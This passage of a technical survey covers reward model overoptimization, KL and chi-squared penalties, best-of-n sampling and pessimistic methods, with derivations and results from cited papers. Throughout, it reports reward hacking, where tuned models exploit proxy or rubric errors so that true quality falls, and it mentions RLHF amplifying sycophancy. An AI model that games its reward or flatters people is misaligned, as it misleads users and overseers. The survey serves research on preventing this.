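The next step changes the language model so that its responses score higher. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives response y, and let π(y) be the tuned model's probability. Tuning maximizes

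E[r̂(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), where KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[log(π(y)/π₀(y))]

Both averages are over the tuned model's responses. The KL divergence is zero if the two models are identical, and it grows as the tuned model favors responses that the starting model rarely gave. The weight β is the regularization strength. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) says the penalty keeps the tuned model to responses that the reward model scores accurately, and preserves variety by preventing a collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

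### The best model for a given β

The objective has an exact solution, which is the starting distribution reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r̂(y)/β) / Z

The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the solution, take the logarithm and solve for the reward:

r̂(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z

Putting this into the objective cancels π₀ and leaves

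β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The term β log Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative. The objective is therefore highest when KL(π ‖ π*) is zero, which happens only if π = π*.

Suppose the starting model gives two responses equally often, and the reward model scores them 0 and 1. The probability of the higher-scoring response rises from 50% to 73% with β = 1, and to 98% with β = 0.25. A response that the starting model never gives keeps a probability of zero, whatever its score. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

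Computing Z would require summing over every possible response, so researchers approximate the solution, usually by reinforcement learning. But the formula still shows how far the model moves for a given β. If the scores of the starting model's responses are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the solution raises the average score by s²/β at a KL divergence of s²/(2β²). The gain is then s√(2·KL), proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, so researchers often plot results against d = √KL.

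### Best-of-n sampling

A simpler method leaves the language model unchanged. It generates n responses to each prompt and returns the one with the highest score. A larger n moves the results further from the starting model, as a smaller β does.

The KL divergence of best-of-n follows from a short calculation. Let u be a response's rank by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The ranks of the starting model's responses are uniform, and the highest of n ranks has density nuⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density, log n + (n − 1)·E[log u]. Since the average of log u under best-of-n is −1/n,

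KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The last two columns of the table assume that scores are normal and give gains in standard deviations.

| n | KL | d | Average gain in score | Highest possible gain at the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 128 | 3.86 | 1.96 | 2.59 | 2.78 |

Best-of-n comes within 10% of the highest gain possible at the same KL in every row. Its KL also grows slowly with n, because doubling n adds at most log 2, or about 0.69.

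*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound on the true KL. If a model gives two responses with equal probability, the true KL cannot exceed log 2 (about 0.69), but the formula gives 3.86 for n = 128. The formula is accurate when the n responses rarely repeat. If no response has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 128, a δ of 3 in 10 million keeps the error below 0.01. Long responses usually meet this condition easily, but one-word answers do not.

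*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) treats β and n as two controls on the strength of optimization. If flattery is more common among a model's high-scoring responses, stronger optimization through either one makes flattery more common.

### True reward against distance

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first extensive measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. They had it label pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

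The gold score rose and then fell as the distance d increased, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues call the decline overoptimization. Two formulas fitted the gold curves well, with different values of a and b for each method.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | d(a − bd) | d(a − b log d) |
| Slope | a − 2bd | a − b − b log d |
| Peak at | d = a/(2b) | d = exp(a/b − 1) |
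| Height of peak | a²/(4b) | b · exp(a/b − 1) |
| Back to zero at | d = a/b | d = exp(a/b) |

Setting each slope to zero gives the location of the peak, and putting that location into the formula gives its height. The best-of-n score peaks at a distance of a/(2b), which a figure caption in the paper mistakenly gives as the maximum score. The best-of-n gain falls to zero at twice the peak distance, or four times the KL at the peak. The reinforcement learning gain falls to zero at e ≈ 2.7 times its peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL at its peak.

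In an invented example with a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold score for best-of-n peaks at d = 2, where the KL is 4 and n is about 147. Generating twice as many responses loses less than 1% of the gain, and it would take about 24 million responses to lose all of it. Best-of-n can therefore work well even if a practitioner can only roughly estimate the right n.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, a KL of about 6, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, a KL of about 10. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot be right very close to the starting model, because its slope there is infinite.

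### What moved the curves

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores. As the proxy grew, b fell smoothly for both methods, while a hardly changed for reinforcement learning. A modest drop in b can matter a lot for reinforcement learning, because the distance at which the gold score peaks depends exponentially on a/b. If a stays fixed and a/b rises from 3 to 4, the peak is 2.7 times as far out and about twice as high.

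More preference data also raised gold scores and reduced overoptimization, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance, which corresponds to a validation loss of 0.693. Repeating the data did not help. Training four times on 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.684, against 0.686 for training once, while 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

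A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher score, but both models' scores peaked at almost the same KL.

Gao and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a proxy can mislead. In the first, the proxy score is the true reward plus independent normal noise. The expected true reward then keeps rising with the score, but only by a fixed share of the proxy gain, which is one half if reward and noise have equal variance. They attribute the decline in true reward mainly to responses unlike the proxy's training data, where the score is less closely related to quality. For example, a proxy trained on data in which longer answers are better may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

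The same formula suggests a benefit from collecting new preferences and retraining the reward model along the way. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and a and b stay the same, the total gain is

d(a − b log d + b log k)

Retraining therefore adds bd log k. Gao and colleagues derived this result but did not test it, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become very short.

### Does the KL penalty improve the frontier?

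In most of their reinforcement learning runs, Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero and let the model's KL distance from the initial policy grow with training. When they varied the penalty, the gold score at a given distance did not change. The penalty made the model stop moving earlier, so it acted like early stopping. It also raised the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between predicted and true reward.

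If this finding holds generally, the choice between a penalty and a step limit is a matter of convenience, because only where the model ends up matters. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to the training settings. Their algorithm also limits how much the model can change in each update, so even the runs with no KL penalty were somewhat constrained.

KL distance was a poor way to compare reinforcement learning with best-of-n. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL distance to reach the same gold score, yet its peak gold score was higher when gold score was plotted against proxy score. A KL limit that suits one method may therefore be badly wrong for the other.

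### Measurements on recent models

The rise and fall has also appeared in newer systems with different kinds of reward. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies best-of-n to models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. As n grew, selection increasingly favored actions with overestimated scores. Randomly choosing among 75 candidates, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen, helped modestly. However, no single degree of randomness was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations under every type of scoring error.

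In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories, using smaller AI judges as the proxy and a 32-billion-parameter judge as the truth. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the large judge more often on existing stories, but training with judges that answered immediately produced the higher-rated writer in seven of eight matched comparisons. In another comparison, training with a reasoning judge that had 79.2% accuracy produced a better writer than training with a later version of the same judge that had 82.3%. As with surrogates in design, accuracy on existing data was a weak guide to the result of optimization.

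The weakest penalty scored highest in their test of β. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the writer's peak rating from 357 to 1,122 on a scale based on pairwise wins. These runs lasted only about 260 steps, so they may have ended before overoptimization set in. The ratings also depend on the large judge, which belongs to the same model family as the proxies. When Raychev and colleagues used a different judge to compare writers trained with the two kinds of judge, it preferred the writer trained with the immediate-answer judge in only 42 of 80 cases.

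In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on medical questions, using an AI judge that checked each response against a rubric, or list of criteria. A stronger judge graded the model every 20 steps. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

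Their remedy removes a random share of the criteria from the reward at each training step, so that the model cannot rely on always satisfying the same ones. When they dropped about half, the average score late in training rose from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions. Peak scores rose less, from 31.2% to 31.5% and from 67.5% to 69.8%. The remedy mostly reduces the harm from stopping too late, which is also the main benefit of conservative objective models (COMs) in the step-by-step curves for design.

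Using a stronger judge during training does not prevent reward hacking if the rubric omits an aspect of quality. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a medical experiment in which leading AI models, judging with the rubric, preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same class of judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The rubric did not cover some aspects of quality, such as factual precision and conciseness, so training could worsen them without lowering the reward.

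### How much movement the preference data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply the link between data and distance that Gao and colleagues could not find. In their model, each possible response has an independent normal reward with standard deviation σ. The dataset holds M comparisons, and a share p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. With a KL budget of K, the gain in true reward is at most

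σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The K part is the gain at that KL from the formula for normal scores. The M part arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data contain no information about the others. Even someone who knew which of the relevant responses was best could gain no more than the expected maximum of about 2pM normal draws, which grows with the square root of log(2pM).

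In practice, the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. Ten times as many comparisons support about 2.3 more units of KL. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases the gain by only about 40%.

To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and best-of-n with up to 8,192 responses. They increased M by adding prompts. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for √M. The peak gain therefore clearly grows slowly with M, but these data barely distinguish √(log M) from log M. The evidence for √(log M) was clearer with the larger proxies.

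The theory assumes that a comparison provides no information about other responses, but a reward model is useful because it generalizes. The upper bound also levels off when K exceeds what the data support, so it does not explain why the true reward falls. The advice gives the rate at which the budget should grow, but the right budget for a particular dataset must be determined another way.

### Rules for stopping

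Most stopping rules for language models rely on a measurement other than the reward model's score. *EvalStop* (2026) stops a training run after several consecutive declines in a separate evaluation and keeps the best version so far. In simulations, it wrongly stopped 1.5% of healthy runs, while a rule that stopped at a fixed point in training cut short about 65%. The simulated curves followed the pattern Gao and colleagues had measured, so the test shows that the rule works if real runs follow that pattern too.

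*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses a detector of overoptimization to decide when to stop optimizing. In tests with a standard reward model and a 7-billion-parameter language model, GPT-4 judged the resulting responses better than those produced with a KL penalty. The paper's explanation is that the penalty also restricts useful changes.

A fixed KL limit is hard to transfer from one model to another. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), training with a KL penalty stayed stable, while training with a reward for randomness instead often led to overoptimization. Without a KL penalty, a model with 2.8 billion parameters was severely overoptimized at a KL similar to what models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters reached without immediate collapse.

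In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that, for methods including best-of-n, the true reward either moves in one direction as n increases or changes direction exactly once. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, uses a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores to find the best setting.

However, the theorem as stated covers any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose the true reward is 1 for responses that the proxy ranks either in the top 0.001% or in the top half but outside the top 1%, and 0 for all others. The average true reward under best-of-n is 0.49 for n = 1, 0.92 for n = 5, about 0.01 for n = 1,000 and nearly 1 for n = 1,000,000. For best-of-n, the conclusion holds if true reward rises and then falls at most once along the proxy's ranking. This is plausible for many reward models, but checking it requires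 true scores.

### Direct preference methods and ensembles

Some methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), skip the separate reward model. DPO writes the reward r̂ as β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) plus a constant for each prompt. The constant cancels in the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so DPO can fit the language model directly to human choices between responses, treating β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) as the reward.

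Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of three sizes to summarize posts, using DPO and two related methods with seven strengths of KL penalty (β). The share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to human-written ones rose and then fell as KL increased. With a weak penalty, most runs peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest models moved furthest from their starting point and got worse almost immediately.

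The formula from reinforcement learning, d(a − b log d), fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, which has the same shape as the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The evidence for a peak is therefore stronger than for either exact curve. For DPO and one of the other methods, accuracy on the preference data had little or no correlation with the quality of the summaries, so it could not be used to decide when to stop.

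Ensembles of reward models apply the idea of pessimism from offline design. Aouad and colleagues cite work by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues as evidence that ensembles can reduce overoptimization. According to the title of the Eisenstein paper, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". We would expect some reward hacking to remain if the ensemble members share some errors, like the straight lines that all missed the same curvature.

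## Where distance limits in design and KL limits agree and differ

In at least one case, a KL penalty and a squared-distance penalty are the same thing. Suppose a generative model produces designs x that follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the surrogate predicts a value of 2x, as in the earlier worked example. Reweighting this distribution by exp(2x/β) gives another normal distribution with the same spread and a mean of 2/β. The KL divergence between two such distributions is half the squared distance between their means, so tuning the model amounts to choosing the mean m that maximizes

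2m − βm²/2

This is the penalized search from the worked example, with m as the distance and λ = β/2. At the solution, the KL divergence is 2/β². If the true value is 2x − x², moving the mean to m raises the average true value by 2m − m², which peaks at m = 1. The best setting is therefore β = 2, which gives a KL divergence of 0.5.

The match extends to several variables. If they are independent, and variable i has standard deviation σᵢ and surrogate slope gᵢ, the KL solution moves its mean by σᵢ²gᵢ/β. On a linear surrogate, normalized gradient ascent moves a design in the same direction, because its steps are also proportional to σᵢ²gᵢ.

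One difference remains even in this case, because the KL penalty preserves the spread of the designs. At m = 1 their average true value is 0, while a search that submits the single design x = 1 gets a value of 1. A model that always produced that one design would have an infinite KL divergence.

### What a KL limit allows and what it requires

A distance limit usually applies to each design separately, but KL divergence is an average over everything a model produces. Suppose the starting model gives a certain response once in a billion times, and the tuned model gives it 1% of the time but otherwise behaves as before. The KL divergence is about 0.15, which is lower than the KL divergence from picking the best of four responses. A limit on how much the probability of any single response can rise would rule this out.

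A KL limit also requires a starting model with known probabilities, such as a language model, which can calculate the probability of any response. An engineer who has only an archive of measured designs must first fit a generative model to it, and that model's probabilities may be wrong for unusual designs. A distance limit needs only the designs and a reasonable way to measure distance between them.

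The third difference is that people can often judge a language model's new responses, whereas offline design allows no new measurements to correct the surrogate. A developer who suspects that the KL penalty is too weak can collect fresh ratings and retrain the reward model. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) notes that such feedback reduces overoptimization but is costly and often impractical to gather.

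### When the errors have heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−at) as t grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the starting model, a model can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with a KL from the starting model arbitrarily close to zero.

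Their construction is simple. Let P(t) be the starting probability of a proxy reward above t. Raise this probability to c/t, keeping the relative probabilities on each side of t the same. The responses above t now contribute at least (c/t) × t = c to the average reward, while the KL is at most about

(c/t) · log(1/P(t))

With a heavy tail, log(1/P(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the KL shrinks to zero as t increases. The table shows this for P(t) = 1/t³ and c = 10. The last column gives the highest possible gain at the same KL for a normally distributed reward with the same standard deviation (about 0.87).

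| Threshold t | Starting share above t | New share above t | KL | Gain in proxy reward | Highest gain if normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 | 15 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 | 15 | 0.48 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 0.02 | 15 | 0.17 |

If the true reward is normal with this standard deviation, the last column also gives an upper limit on the gain in true reward, so at least 14.8 of the 15 units in the bottom row are error. A larger β does not help, because the constant Z in the formula for the best model is infinite for every β.

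The theorem shows that such models exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues point out that other models can score just as well on the penalized objective while improving the true reward, and that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. A bounded reward removes the problem but can create another. For example, clipping a stock-trading agent's profit signal removes its incentive to increase gains or reduce losses beyond the clipping limits.

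Light-tailed errors can be much less harmful. With the independent normal noise that Gao and colleagues described, tuning raises the average true reward by s²/β, where s is the standard deviation of the true reward, however large the noise is. Kwa and colleagues state more generally that the true reward rises without limit as β approaches zero if the tails are lighter than exponential, as normal tails are. With exponential tails, the penalized objective has no best solution once β is small enough.

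It also matters whether the error is independent of the true reward. In one of the paper's examples, the true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy is exact except when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The highest proxy scores then come almost entirely from that middle range. The paper gives the average true reward of these top-scoring responses as 0 in the limit, but it should be 1, because responses near the upper end of the range need the smallest errors to reach a high score. With either value, the true reward stops improving, even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true reward.

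To find out which kind of tail real reward models have, Kwa and colleagues used an open reward model to score 16,000 responses from a 7-billion-parameter chat model. The scores looked roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A model that produced the highest-scoring one they found 1% of the time would have a KL of about 13 and gain only about 0.02 in reward. Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw true reward fall, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and true reward are not independent in practice. Their search covered a tiny share of the possible sequences, so it does not rule out heavy tails.

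The surrogates that cause this failure also make a squared-distance penalty ineffective. When the starting distribution is normal, predictions have a heavy tail if they grow faster than the square of the distance. On such a surrogate, the penalty λr² never stops the search, however large λ is, but a fixed maximum distance does. The predictions of ReLU networks grow at most linearly with distance, so they avoid this problem, though they can still be badly wrong within any given distance.

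### Chi-squared divergence

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the factor π(y)/π₀(y). Chi-squared divergence averages the factor itself:

χ² = E[π(y)/π₀(y)] − 1

The average is again over the tuned model's responses. In the earlier example, tuning makes one response 10 million times more common, so that the model gives it 1% of the time. This response adds about 0.16 to the KL but 100,000 to χ². In the table, χ² rises from 10,000 to 1,000,000 as the KL falls toward zero.

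Chi-squared divergence tracks uncertainty more closely because it limits how much a reward model's accuracy can deteriorate. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the reward model on the starting model's responses. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

average error on the tuned model's responses ≤ ε√(1 + χ²)

KL has no such bound. With ε = 0.1, the reward model could overestimate the one-in-a-billion response by about 3,200, which would inflate the tuned model's average score by about 32 at a KL of 0.15. The χ² bound also explains why the effective sample size is useful, since the effective sample size is close to n/(1 + χ²) when there are many measurements.

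Subtracting ε√(1 + χ²) from the average predicted reward gives a lower bound on the average true reward for every tuned model at once. The argument for the LCB therefore applies to whole distributions as well as single designs. An engineer can estimate ε from held-out data drawn from the starting distribution. The bound requires the errors to have finite variance, so chi-squared limits also fail when the errors have extremely heavy tails.

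Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a related bound from the correlation ρ between proxy and true reward on the starting model's outputs:

(gain in true reward)/s ≥ (1/ρ) · [(gain in proxy reward)/ŝ − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)]

Here s and ŝ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the starting model. In the normal example at the start of this section, ρ is about 0.82 and χ² is exp(m²) − 1. The guaranteed gain reaches its maximum of 0.77 at m ≈ 0.87. The true gain there is 0.98, almost the maximum of 1. If the measured designs were random draws from the starting distribution, an engineer could estimate every quantity in this bound without testing a new design.

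However, for a linear surrogate and a normal starting distribution, even a correlation of 0.99 guarantees an improvement only up to a total shift of about 2.4 standard deviations. Two typical materials in the Superconductor dataset are about 13 standard deviations apart.

### How the two penalties change the best model

If the penalty is (β/2)χ², the best model multiplies each starting probability by

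max(0, (r̂(y) − c)/β)

where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to 1. The multiplier rises in a straight line with the reward, while a KL penalty makes it rise exponentially. For rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, no response can become more than 11 times as likely under the chi-squared penalty. Under the KL penalty, the factor can be about 22,000.

In an example from Huang and colleagues, a safe response is worth 0.5, and the starting model gives it half of the time. Two rare responses, one worth 1 and the other 0, each have a probability of 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons in the data. All other responses are worth 0. The data may contain neither rare response, so the reward model can easily mistake the bad one for the good one. The table shows how far the tuned model's average true reward falls short of always giving the safe response, assuming this mistake and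 n = 10,000.

| β | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.0003 |
| 0.025 | 0.50 | 0.0006 |

Both penalties are too cautious at β = 1. The KL penalty works well at β = 0.1, but at β = 0.05 the tuned model gives the bad response most of the time. The chi-squared penalty works well over the whole lower range of β. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate example to prove that a KL penalty can fail at every β.

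Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. It replaces the logarithm of π/π₀ with π/π₀ plus its logarithm, which amounts to penalizing both divergences. Let C be 1 + χ² for any rival model. Apart from constants, χPO falls short of that rival by at most

ε√C + βC + ε²/β

where ε now measures the error in learning from the preferences. The second term is the loss from too much caution and the third is the loss from too little. The best β is about ε/√C, but C depends on which rival is worth matching. Setting β near ε works for all rivals, with a looser bound of about εC. Huang and colleagues write that it is unclear how to choose the best β from data.

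The experiment compared χPO with DPO by training a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize posts. The table gives the share of summaries that GPT-4o preferred to a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

DPO and χPO perform about equally at DPO's usual setting (first row). χPO is much better when β is too small or training lasts too long, so its main benefit is that it tolerates bad settings. This may be partly because χPO stayed closer to the starting model in KL at the same β. Comparing the methods at equal KL would show whether χPO also improves the trade-off between performance and KL.

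The evidence from Laidlaw and colleagues is similar. They tuned a language model against a small reward model and treated the score of a larger one as the true reward. With the best setting for each penalty, the chi-squared penalty reached a true reward of 16.94 and the KL penalty reached 16.81, compared with 16.37 for the starting model and 9.16 with no penalty. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the variation between KL runs.

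In their other tasks, which involve sequences of decisions, what the penalty applied to mattered more. In one task, controlling a simulated patient's insulin, a policy can stay close to the starting policy in each decision by giving slightly less insulin at every step, and still push glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalizing changes in individual decisions produced no improvement over the starting policy, while penalizing changes in the states and actions the policy reached produced a large improvement with either divergence. The distinction disappears when there is only one decision, as in design. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework.

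All these comparisons used the true reward to pick the best penalty strength, which offline selection does not allow.

### Pessimism for best-of-n sampling

In best-of-n sampling, n controls both how many responses the method considers and how hard it exploits the reward model. The highest rank has density nuⁿ⁻¹, so 1 + χ² is n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2. The average error can therefore grow as √n, while the KL grows only as log n. For n = 128, the average error can be eight times as large as on ordinary responses.

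Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound the shortfall of best-of-n from a rival model. Apart from constants and logarithms, the bound is

C/n + ε√n

The first term falls as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a response as good as the rival's. The second term is the harm from reward errors. With the best n, the shortfall is proportional to ε^(2/3), and best-of-n provably cannot do better in general. The best achievable rate is proportional to ε. Ignoring constant factors, if ε is 0.01, the shortfall is about 0.05 with best-of-n and 0.01 at the best achievable rate.

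Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, samples from the chi-squared solution without retraining the language model:

- Draw n responses and score them with the reward model.
- Find the constant c for which the multipliers max(0, (r̂ − c)/β) average 1 over these responses.
- Go through a second batch of responses, accepting each with a probability proportional to its multiplier, and return the first one accepted.

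The number of responses n and the amount of caution β are now separate settings. For rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall is at most about ε√C + βC + ε²/β for any n above roughly 1/β. With the right β, the method reaches the best achievable rate. Sampling from the KL solution in the same way could take about e^(1/β) responses. For β = 0.1, that is about 22,000 instead of a small multiple of 10.

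Huang and colleagues tested the pessimistic method on school mathematics and on harder questions in mathematics and chemistry, drawing up to 8,192 responses from a small language model. On the school problems, with the weakest of four reward models, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the language model alone, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1%, slightly more than the pessimistic method's 12.4%.

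Across three sets of questions and four reward models, the pessimistic method had the higher average in eight of 12 comparisons, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The setup also favored the pessimistic method, because the experimenters chose the best β for each task but fixed n at 8,192 for best-of-n. Huang and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the close results. When every answer is either right or wrong, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is also nearly optimal.

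### Using both limits in design

A KL limit and a pessimistic surrogate can be complementary in design. In *Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024) start with a diffusion model trained on a large collection of valid designs, such as natural DNA sequences, and a smaller set of measured designs. Their method, BRAID, tunes the diffusion model to maximize

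E[f̂(x) − g(x)] − α · KL(p ‖ p₀)

where p₀ is the original diffusion model, p is the tuned one, and g(x) is an estimate of how wrong the surrogate could be at x. The KL term discourages invalid designs, and g discourages designs unlike the measured ones. Neither can replace the other. A sequence may look perfectly natural but lie far from anything in the measured set, while an uncertainty estimate contains no direct information about which designs are valid.

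In the normal example, with the ideal uncertainty estimate g(x) = x², the tuned designs have mean 2/(α + 2) and variance α/(α + 2). With α = 0.1, the mean and the average true value are both about 0.95. Without g, the same α moves the mean to 20, where the average true value is −361. A valid uncertainty estimate therefore makes a weak KL penalty safe. If the estimate is half as large as it should be, the mean moves to 1.8 and the average true value drops to 0.24, so the choice of α matters again.

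BRAID's guarantee combines the LCB argument with a cost for leaving the original model. If g is at least as large as the surrogate's error at every valid design, then for any rival distribution q,

E[f under q] − E[f under p] ≤ α · KL(q ‖ p₀) + 2 · E[g under q]

The method performs nearly as well as any distribution that stays close to the original model and on which the surrogate is reliable. Such a distribution may be better than every measured design if the surrogate extrapolates well, but the theorem does not guarantee that one this good exists.

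For continuous designs such as images, BRAID's KL penalty is in practice a squared distance. Each step of the diffusion model draws from a normal distribution, and the tuned and original models use the same variance, so the KL for a step is the squared distance between their means divided by twice that variance.

Uehara and colleagues tested BRAID on about 700,000 DNA sequences that regulate gene activity and about 300,000 RNA sequences that affect protein production. The training data excluded the top 5% of the DNA sequences and the top 40% of the RNA sequences. A neural network fitted to separate data served as the oracle. BRAID's designs scored higher than those from the same procedure without g, even though both used the same KL penalty (α = 0.001). In a third test, on images, tuning without g sometimes produced nearly identical pictures regardless of the prompt.

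These results suggest that a KL penalty alone, at least one this weak, does not prevent overestimation in design. They don't show that BRAID would work as well offline, because Uehara and colleagues allowed each method 2,400 oracle evaluations to choose the strength of g and the stopping point. The learned oracle may itself overrate unusual sequences.
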